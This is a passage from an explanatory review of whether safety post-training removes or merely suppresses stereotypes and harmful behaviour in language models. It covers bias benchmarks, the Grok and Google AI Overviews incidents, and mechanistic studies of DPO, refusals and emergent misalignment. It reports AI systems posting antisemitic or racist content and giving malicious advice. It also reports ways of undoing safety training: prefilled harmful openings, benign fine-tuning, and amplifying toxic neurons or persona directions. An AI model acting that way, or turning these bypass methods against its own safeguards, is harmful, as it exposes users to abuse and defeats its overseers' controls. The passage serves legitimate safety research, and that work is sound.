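One would expect this pattern if refusal training had taught the models to avoid insults but not the corresponding compliments. The effect is small, though, since even for race the models refused fewer than one in seven negative prompts. Kumar and colleagues say models are 4 to 10 times more likely to refuse the negative version, which is about right for race and caste, but the ratio is close to two for religion and health.

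The paper also suggests that some biases score high because developers have given them little attention. Caste has one published benchmark and an average score of 0.727, while race has seven benchmarks and a score of 0.606. The relationship between benchmarks and scores is loose, since gender, with eight benchmarks, scores about the same as geography, with one, and GPT-5.4-mini scores slightly higher on gender than on caste. But if developers have never worked on caste bias, a stereotypical answer about caste does not show that safety training hid the bias.

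All six authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI models and so has a commercial interest in showing that developers' own safety training falls short. They released their prompts and the models' outputs, so others can check the scores.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use the length of that reasoning as a rough substitute for the reaction times in the original Implicit Association Test (IAT). Lee and Lai (2026), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gave five such models sorting tasks modelled on the IAT and counted their reasoning tokens. The models generally used more tokens when the instructions went against a stereotype than when the instructions followed one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite.

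A consistent difference in token counts is a sign that a model processes the two pairings differently, which would be surprising if it had learned no association between the group and the attribute. The count alone does not show why the model used more tokens. It might need more steps because a pairing is unfamiliar, or because it checks the instructions for mistakes. It might also consider whether a request is offensive, which would add tokens to the stereotypical pairing instead. Two models with the same association but different post-training could therefore produce opposite results, so Claude's reversal is not evidence that it lacks the association.

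Reasoning tokens also differ from reaction times because they are text that the model has learned to write, and developers can train it to reason briefly or at length. A model could use 50 extra tokens on an unfamiliar pairing and still sort every word as instructed, so a difference in token count need not lead to a biased decision.

Reasoning can change the answers too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* ran the labelling exercise from Bai and colleagues 50 times for each stereotype and model, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not all. This matters for audits because some developers offer both modes from the same weights. If the bias score falls when a user switches reasoning on, the model still encodes the association.

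### Stereotypes in free writing

Letting a model write freely avoids the problem of forced choices. *StereoTales*, mostly by researchers at the AI testing company Giskard, tested 23 models in ten languages by having them write stories. Each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, one for every combination of 79 character attributes and 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, for a total of about 650,000 stories.

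The researchers measured each association by its lift, which is how often a trait appears among characters with a given attribute divided by how often it appears among all characters. If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. They kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and classed it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

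All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with around 200 benign ones. Twelve linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, an older multiple-choice benchmark for social bias, and that score alone would suggest the problem is nearly solved.

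The stories are stronger evidence than Decision Making because nothing in the prompt asked the models to connect religion with a profession, but they don't show where the connection came from. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, and the researchers suggest that shared pretraining data and similar post-training probably caused this. Developers may have left associations from the pretraining data untouched, or their post-training may have failed to remove the associations or even strengthened them. Some developers also train on text from other companies' models, which could spread an association without either cause.

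The results for different languages are a further reason not to assume suppression. Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English prompts, for example, tended to produce descriptions of Latin American immigrants with little education. If post-training had hidden an association only in English, that association should still appear in the other nine languages. Associations confined to one or two languages are easier to explain by differences in what people write in those languages. An audit in English alone would miss many of them.

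The researchers also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were, and the ratings agreed fairly well with the human panel's (rank correlation 0.62). Compared with people, however, the models overrated harm in gender stereotypes and underrated it in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income. This may be a result of uneven post-training, since fairness research has long focused on gender. It could also reflect how often each subject comes up in the pretraining data.

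The researchers also compared different instructions. Forbidding stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations, while encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. Instructions do not change a model's weights, so the associations were suppressed rather than removed, even though the improvement appeared in an indirect test. Developers could presumably train a model to suppress associations in a similar way, and auditors who later used the same method might mistake this for removal.

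### Incidents as case reports

An incident can reveal behaviour that no auditor thought to test, but it usually has several possible causes. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and on 12 July blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The company said the update had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. It said Grok had echoed extremist posts because the update restored old instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

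Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also blamed the training data. In June, before the incident, he had complained that models were trained on too much uncorrected "garbage" and had proposed that Grok rewrite the whole body of human knowledge so that xAI could retrain on the result. After the incident, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation, but that too much garbage was coming from the underlying model. He promised more selective training data for the next model.

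Both explanations could be true, since the instructions may have triggered the posts while pretraining supplied some of the content. If xAI's account is correct, the same weights had behaved differently under other instructions. The case would then resemble the mechanism Wolf and colleagues proposed, in which a prompt brings out behaviour that was already possible but rare. Withdrawing the instructions would also have suppressed that behaviour without removing anything from the model.

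The Grok case does not establish how much the training data contributed. Grok was reading users' posts as it wrote, and even a model trained on carefully filtered data might copy extremist material in its input. To separate the effect of the training data from that of the posts, researchers would have to give the same instructions and posts to a model trained on different data. Musk's promise of better data suggests he believed the training data was a cause, but he did not report such a comparison.

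A second case, in August 2026, involved Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Tangermann and Christian ran their own searches after a Reddit user's discovery and reported the results in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026). When they entered "I'm alone with an African", they got advice to lock the door and call emergency services if they were in danger or felt unsafe. They got similar advice about people from India and many other countries.

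In France, a viral video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout drew attention to the same problem. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, describes its two searches. The summary recommended that a woman alone with an Italian enjoy the Italian charm while listening to her intuition if she felt unsafe, but for a woman alone with an Algerian, it gave the police number by the second sentence. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that accusations of racial bias had swept the French media. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the episode with *StereoTales*.

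These searches are more informative than most incidents because they change only the nationality. If the difference persists when people repeat the searches, the nationality must have affected the answer. Repetition is needed because answers may also differ for other reasons. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a hostile summary when the query named a Muslim but saw nothing comparable for a Christian or a Hindu. Other users reported similar answers about other religions. Mitra, who studies search systems, thinks the results almost certainly vary with the place, time or user. Google may also sample from several possible answers, so two screenshots could differ by chance.

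AI Overviews draw on online sources, so even a reliable difference could come from the web pages that the search retrieved. Saliou's further tests make it less likely that the fault is limited to Google's search. She put similar questions to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones and portrayed *gitans*, a French term for some Romani people, as dangerous.

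Safety training may have shaped the form of the answers. Advice to call the police is appropriate for someone in danger, and the nationality may have affected whether the model treated the search as a call for help. If so, a stereotype would have appeared as cautious, polite advice, which a filter designed to catch insults would probably let through.

Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), a machine-written summary, dates Google's public acknowledgement to 20 August and reports that within days the same searches produced neutral answers that asked for more context. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, also reported a correction. A few days is very little time to retrain a large model from scratch on different data. Google more likely used instructions, a filter or a limited adjustment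 to the model, much as it blocked labels in Google Photos in 2015 after an offensive error. Because such a repair could leave the association in the model, the neutral answers are weak evidence that it is gone.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An audit that finds a stereotype in a finished model shows that post-training did not remove the stereotype completely. To show that post-training suppressed it, researchers also need to know how the model behaved before post-training. For example, if a finished model gives stereotypical answers to 5% of direct questions and 60% of indirect ones, at least three histories could have led to that result.

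| Base model, direct questions | Base model, indirect questions | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Direct answers improved and indirect ones did not, as one would expect from suppression |
| 5% | 60% | No measurable effect on the bias, which may never have been treated |
| 60% | 90% | Both improved, possibly through partial removal |

In the second history, the base model already gave few stereotypical answers to direct questions. That could happen if the web contained many explicit statements that such discrimination is wrong and many stories that repeat the stereotype. An audit of the finished model would find the same 5% and 60% whichever history was true. Kumar and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not tell these histories apart. *StereoTales* compared 23 models with one another but not with their own earlier versions.

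Such comparisons need tasks that work on both base and post-trained models. A base model may not answer a direct question, so an apparent change in bias after post-training could mean only that the model learned to answer. The dialect test helps here because researchers can measure the probability that a model assigns to each adjective after a text, without needing a complete reply.

In an early comparison of this sort, Hofmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the second of which had received training on human feedback. GPT-3.5 expressed more favourable views of African Americans when asked directly, but its hidden bias against speakers of African American English was no smaller than GPT-3's. This fits the first history better than the others. However, the models also differed in other ways, so feedback training may not account for the whole change.

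In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B themselves, using several methods for learning from human preferences, including DPO. They then tested the resulting models with direct questions and the dialect test. They concluded that current methods are inadequate for reducing covert bias against African Americans, and found that fine-tuning on example answers before preference training made existing biases harder to change.

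Because Barnhart and colleagues controlled the training, they could say more than an outside auditor about what each stage had changed. Their result does not explain why the covert bias survived. If the preference data rarely involve African American English, the training has little chance to change how the model treats people who speak it. Barnhart and colleagues call for better datasets and data curation. A fairer test of whether preference training can remove the bias would train on matched texts in both dialects, reward equal treatment, and then measure the bias on decisions not included in the training.

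## What researchers find inside safety-trained models

Researchers compared the internal activity of four models before and after post-training and found that the weights that promote toxic words were almost unchanged. Researchers disagree more about how the training keeps those weights from affecting the output.

### Directions and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The model uses the final vector to compute the probability of each possible next token. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, 24 layers, and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

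Such a vector is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the 1,024 numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction. If *h* is the model's activity and φ is the concept's direction, with length 1, then the projection φ · *h* measures how strongly the concept is present. The projection is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. In two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 1) and φ is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation, because researchers have found concepts that no single direction captures.

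A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. For toxicity, researchers run toxic and harmless comments through the model and record its activity as 1,024 numbers. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum best separates the two sets. The list of weights is the direction. A flexible probe can score well just by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the first probe is right 94% of the time and the second 60%, only the 34-point difference is evidence that the activity encodes toxicity.

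Even a good probe may find information that the model does not use. After reading "the Varns", a model might contain a trace of "lazy" that no later layer uses, or the probe might be responding to another feature that often accompanies laziness. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with almost every harmful test prompt. Its internal activity still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the direction associated with refusal was intact, so a probe would not have revealed the tampering.

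Researchers therefore also test a direction by intervening on it. One method subtracts the projection, replacing *h* with *h* − (φ · *h*)φ. In the two-dimensional example, this leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on φ is zero. If the model's behaviour changes, the model was probably using something along that direction, but if nothing changes, the same information may still be elsewhere in the model. A second method, activation patching, copies activity from one run or version of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

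### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

They then looked for weights that push the model's activity in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. Neuron *i* has a key vector *k*ᵢ, which determines how strongly the neuron responds, and a value vector *v*ᵢ, which the neuron adds to the model's activity in proportion to that response. Together the neurons of a layer add

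*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*₄₀₉₆*v*₄₀₉₆, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*k*ᵢ · *h*)

The function σ passes on large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. The responses *m*ᵢ vary with the text, but the value vectors are fixed weights. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and checked which words each one made more likely. Several promoted swearwords, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

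To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, the researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the value vectors from the final layer's activity lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Both changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

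Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one harmless and one toxic, for sentences from Wikipedia. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. But the weights, including the toxic value vectors, hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the activity reaching the toxic neurons. This shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, moved the activity away from the neurons' keys, so they responded more weakly.

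Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. In GPT-2, such neurons have slightly negative activations instead of zero, so a change to a neuron's value vector has a much smaller effect on the rest of the model, in the opposite direction. Each neuron has a negligible effect, but thousands together can steer the model away from toxic words while barely changing its other predictions.

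Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them. To confirm this, they amplified the keys of only seven toxic neurons in the trained model. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and its predictions of ordinary text got no worse. The edit gave the model no new examples of toxic text, so the weights must still have held what the model needed to produce it. The edit is weaker evidence of how DPO had lowered toxicity, because amplifying toxic neurons might make a model more toxic regardless of what had restrained it.

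Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested more directly whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO and left the other neurons' weights and settings unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium and less in three newer models: 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

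The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction, and the others contributed more. Some of the neurons that now contributed less were "anti-toxic", meaning their value vectors point away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether they were toxic or anti-toxic and whether their original response was positive or negative. In GPT-2 and Mistral, copying the post-DPO activity of all four groups into the original models lowered toxicity more than DPO had. It achieved about 94% of DPO's reduction in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

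Adjusting the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, without using DPO, lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences then overlapped less with the real text. This method changes no weights, so toxicity can fall greatly while everything the model learned is still in place.

Yang and colleagues reject the idea that a few toxic neurons explain DPO's effect, but they agree that the training leaves harmful abilities in the model, "thinly masked". They infer that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back, but their patching experiments did not test this prediction. Their four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

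Both papers suggest that the changes were small because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Lee and colleagues contrast DPO with fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which usually has no such penalty. An earlier study had found that this kind of fine-tuning adds localised "wrappers" in late layers.

### Race and colour in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model that rejects racial stereotypes when asked directly may still produce them in word associations. They wrote 9,232 prompts, matching direct and indirect versions for length, wording and content. In a direct prompt, the model is asked how far it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In an indirect prompt, it has to pair "black" and "white" with such words itself. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the direct statements and, on indirect prompts,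 pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers to direct prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" paired with negative words on indirect prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The base model's scores show that the indirect answers got worse after post-training. An audit of the post-trained model alone would have suggested that training had fixed the direct answers and left the indirect ones unchanged.

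Sun and colleagues suspected that post-training had changed how the model interprets "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. Only 38.5% of pairings were biased when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced those words. The share was 93.6% when a prefix indicated that the words were colours, close to the result for the ambiguous prompts.

To examine this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, the researchers recorded its activity on "black" and "white" in the indirect prompts and inserted that activity into a question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over the layers. In the post-trained model, the ambiguous prompts scored 0.188, almost the same as prompts explicitly about colour (0.189), while names scored −0.345. In the base model, all three scores were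 between −0.04 and −0.02, so the activity fitted both meanings about equally well.

Based on this, Sun and colleagues propose that the safeguards learned in post-training activate only when the model represents race. If the early layers represent "black" as a colour, the safeguards stay inactive and the model completes the stereotype.

They tested the idea by making the post-trained 8B model represent race more strongly. Inserting the model's own activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. This worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. Fine-tuning the first 20 layers lowered the share of biased pairings to 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for the last 12. Early-layer fine-tuning also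 reduced biased answers to direct prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%.

These results show that representing race affects the pairings, but they are weaker evidence that the effect comes from activating safeguards. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct prompts before the intervention, so it had few effective safeguards to activate. The fine-tuning examples also taught more than the meaning of a word. One states that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, and material like this could reduce stereotyping by itself. Copying activity into the model avoids that problem, but it left the share of biased pairings well above 50%.

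It is also unclear how far the 91.4% reflects a racial stereotype. English has many negative uses of "black" that come from the colour, such as "a black mood", and a model that represents the word as a colour might reproduce those. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. This rule is sensible for judging harm to readers, but it does not show which association the model is using.

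Post-training can also strengthen a bias that is barely present in the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change their answers because of a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. In four of the five base models, such changes were 0.2–4% as common as in the post-trained versions. The base models had a faint internal direction for the bias, which post-training made three to five times stronger.

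### The first words of a refusal

Refusal training mostly changes the start of a model's answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base models begin their answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, so refusal training can prevent many harmful answers by changing only the first few words.

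To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Training can make harmful answers very rare by lowering only the probability of a harmful opening. If that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.001 while the probability of continuing harmfully stays at 0.6, harmful answers become 700 times rarer, but an answer that has started harmfully still continues that way 60% of the time. The Llama chat model behaved much like this. It almost never complied with the harmful requests under normal conditions, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first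 40 were.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start by complying and then change course. Reward training scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model gets almost no feedback on what to do after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related theoretical account that attributes the shallowness to language models' tendency to continue a text in a way that is consistent with what came before.

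They proposed adding the missing cases to the training data. They wrote 256 examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and in about half of the training cases the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary requests with its original answers. After this training, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already supplied, the Llama chat model went on to give a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same 330 requests, an attack that uses optimised prompts succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%, so the model remained fairly vulnerable to it. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the Llama model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

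The retrained model's predictions continued to differ from the base model's much further into harmful answers. This makes suppression more robust, but the training examples teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, and it can do so without losing any knowledge of the rest.

Qi and colleagues also tried to protect refusals from later fine-tuning by limiting how much the training could change the probabilities of a response's first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests with the limits and 88.9% without them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose such limits, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users keep them.

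Later studies suggest that shallowness is common but depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It trains models to write an explicit assessment before answering, which moves most of the change from training out of the refusal phrase and into that assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with DPO in stages. Its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

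Even when safety training changes a model's output only shallowly, the model can still contain information that an answer is harmful while it continues to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's activity there. This activity separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer.

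### Larger models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal source of harmful behaviour in GPT-4o, a large commercial model. They fine-tuned it on bad advice about narrow subjects such as car maintenance. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example suggesting a bank robbery to a user who needed money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

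To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, obtained 2.1 million directions, and looked for those that became more active after the fine-tuning. One, which they named the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers. Refusal training had given little protection, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the refusal-trained version after the same fine-tuning.

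Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single direction made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only a fifth of the directions they selected made answers misaligned at all. In the three smaller models, random directions had almost no effect, so the misalignment there was not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

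Researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective directions and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the directions come from pretraining, but the documents came from a public corpus, used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed data. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, so the form of the text matters as well as its subject.

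A model needs some representation of cruel characters to write a convincing villain or recognise abuse, so a toxic persona inside it is not necessarily a defect. The experiments show that this representation can still drive the model's behaviour after post-training, at least when researchers amplify it.

Much of this evidence comes from small models. Lee et al. and Yang et al. studied DPO in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Sun et al. made their main internal measurements on a model of that size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns against extending findings about particular components or layers to untested models. In the cases studied, traces of toxic language and malicious personas survived post-training, and modest internal changes could bring the behaviour back. These results do not rule out that post-training also removed part of an association.

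## Whether associations return after further training

Studies of model internals have not settled whether post-training removes part of an association. Researchers can estimate how much of the association remains by training the model further and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns.

### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the amount of further training, in steps, tokens or examples, that brings a behaviour back to a chosen level. Researchers divide it by the cost for a control, a model that never learned the behaviour:

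relearning ratio = cost for the treated model / cost for the control

Suppose post-training has stopped a model from calling Varns lazy, but further training on 50 sentences brings the probability of "lazy" after "the Varns are" back to 0.30. If a control model that was never trained on text about the Varns takes 5,000 sentences to reach the same probability, the ratio of the two counts is 0.01, and most of the association probably survived post-training. If the control takes only 60 sentences, the ratio is 0.83, which is consistent with nearly complete removal.

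A fair control has the same architecture and training as the treated model, apart from the association, and relearns from the same material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) also train each model at several learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and compare the fastest recoveries. With only one rate, the result could depend on which model that rate happened to suit. The treated model and the control should also start at a similar level, or the treated model may recover faster only because it had less to relearn.

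Pretraining a control model is expensive, so many researchers instead retrain on data that cannot teach the behaviour, as Deeb and Roger did with separate facts. For hazardous knowledge, benign fine-tuning on data such as mathematics problems serves the same purpose. Benign fine-tuning gives weaker evidence about propensities, because a model can learn a general habit from it, such as doing whatever the user asks.

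### A wrapper over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test on tasks simple enough to trace inside the model. They pretrained small models to count letters in a string. Some of these models counted almost only the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter *b*. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining tended to take this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting *a* again.

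The researchers then retrained the models on the original task. A control model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed about 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly. Fine-tuned models that had plenty of practice with *b* in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps, at most 22% of the control's total. Those with little practice needed about 3,000 steps, or 67%, so fine-tuning had damaged their old ability considerably more.

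A second experiment is closer to removing an unwanted behaviour. Jain and colleagues pretrained models on simple English stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After fine-tuning, one model still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model pretrained on stories without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

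| Retraining steps | Stories with a twist, treated model | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The treated model passed 50% within 30 steps, while the control took more than 300, so the ratio at that level is below 0.1. By 3,000 steps the treated model had lost its lead, so a researcher who checked only then would have seen no sign of suppression. These percentages are rough, as nearly all those in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. The training loss is a finer measure and supports the same conclusion. In treated models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

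The learning rate also matters. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, which is normal practice for language models. In the letter-counting models, probes found a real loss of the old ability only at the higher rate, and only in models that had rarely counted *b* before. Fine-tuning at a low rate therefore usually adds only a thin wrapper, but a higher rate can weaken the underlying ability.

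### Safety lost through harmless training

Jain and colleagues warned that a company could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it for an unrelated task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful requests the models carried out rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect.

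Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 refusal examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples raised the rates much further, but this increase is weaker evidence of suppression because those examples could themselves teach harmful behaviour.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmless version with newer models. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests.

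| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random Alpaca examples | 10,000 Alpaca examples | 10,000 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 36.75% | 23.75% | 79.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 26.25% | 61.75% | 80.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50% | 26.25% | 61.75% | 78.50% |

After training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5 lost far more of its safety than Llama 3, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage varies significantly between models. Other results in the table make it doubtful that Llama 3 is generally more resistant to this damage. It did worst of the three models after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and after training on Dolly it carried out 79% of the harmful requests. Llama 3.1, its close relative, did as badly as Qwen2.5 after training on the larger Alpaca set. The Dolly result for Qwen2.5 may be a copying error, because its scores on three benchmarks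 are identical to Llama 3's in a different experiment.

The choice of harmless examples mattered more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues scored each Dolly example by how far it would push the model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Llama 3 carried out 91% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, but only 2% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, which was less than before any fine-tuning. A model that stays safe after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset may therefore fail after another, so a single run can show that a harmful association was only suppressed but cannot establish that it was removed.

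The fine-tuned Llama 3's internal activity still clearly differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the model had become more compliant with both. Leaving out the riskiest 20% of the Alpaca examples lowered Qwen2.5's rate from 61.75% to 26.75%. This kind of post-training data curation protects the refusals but doesn't remove the harmful associations they hide.

### The pull of pretraining

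The reason safety training is so easily undone is less clear. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards their pretraining data. They treat a language model as a compression program. With an ideal code, a token with probability *p* under the model takes up −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and one with 0.125 takes three. Training on several datasets is then equivalent to compressing them together, and a model with limited capacity achieves the shortest total length by favouring the largest dataset.

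Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller safety data, and *D*₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues prove that as *D*₃ grows, the model compresses both earlier datasets less well, and that, up to a constant factor,

rate of loss on *D*₂ = *k* × rate of loss on *D*₁, where *k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

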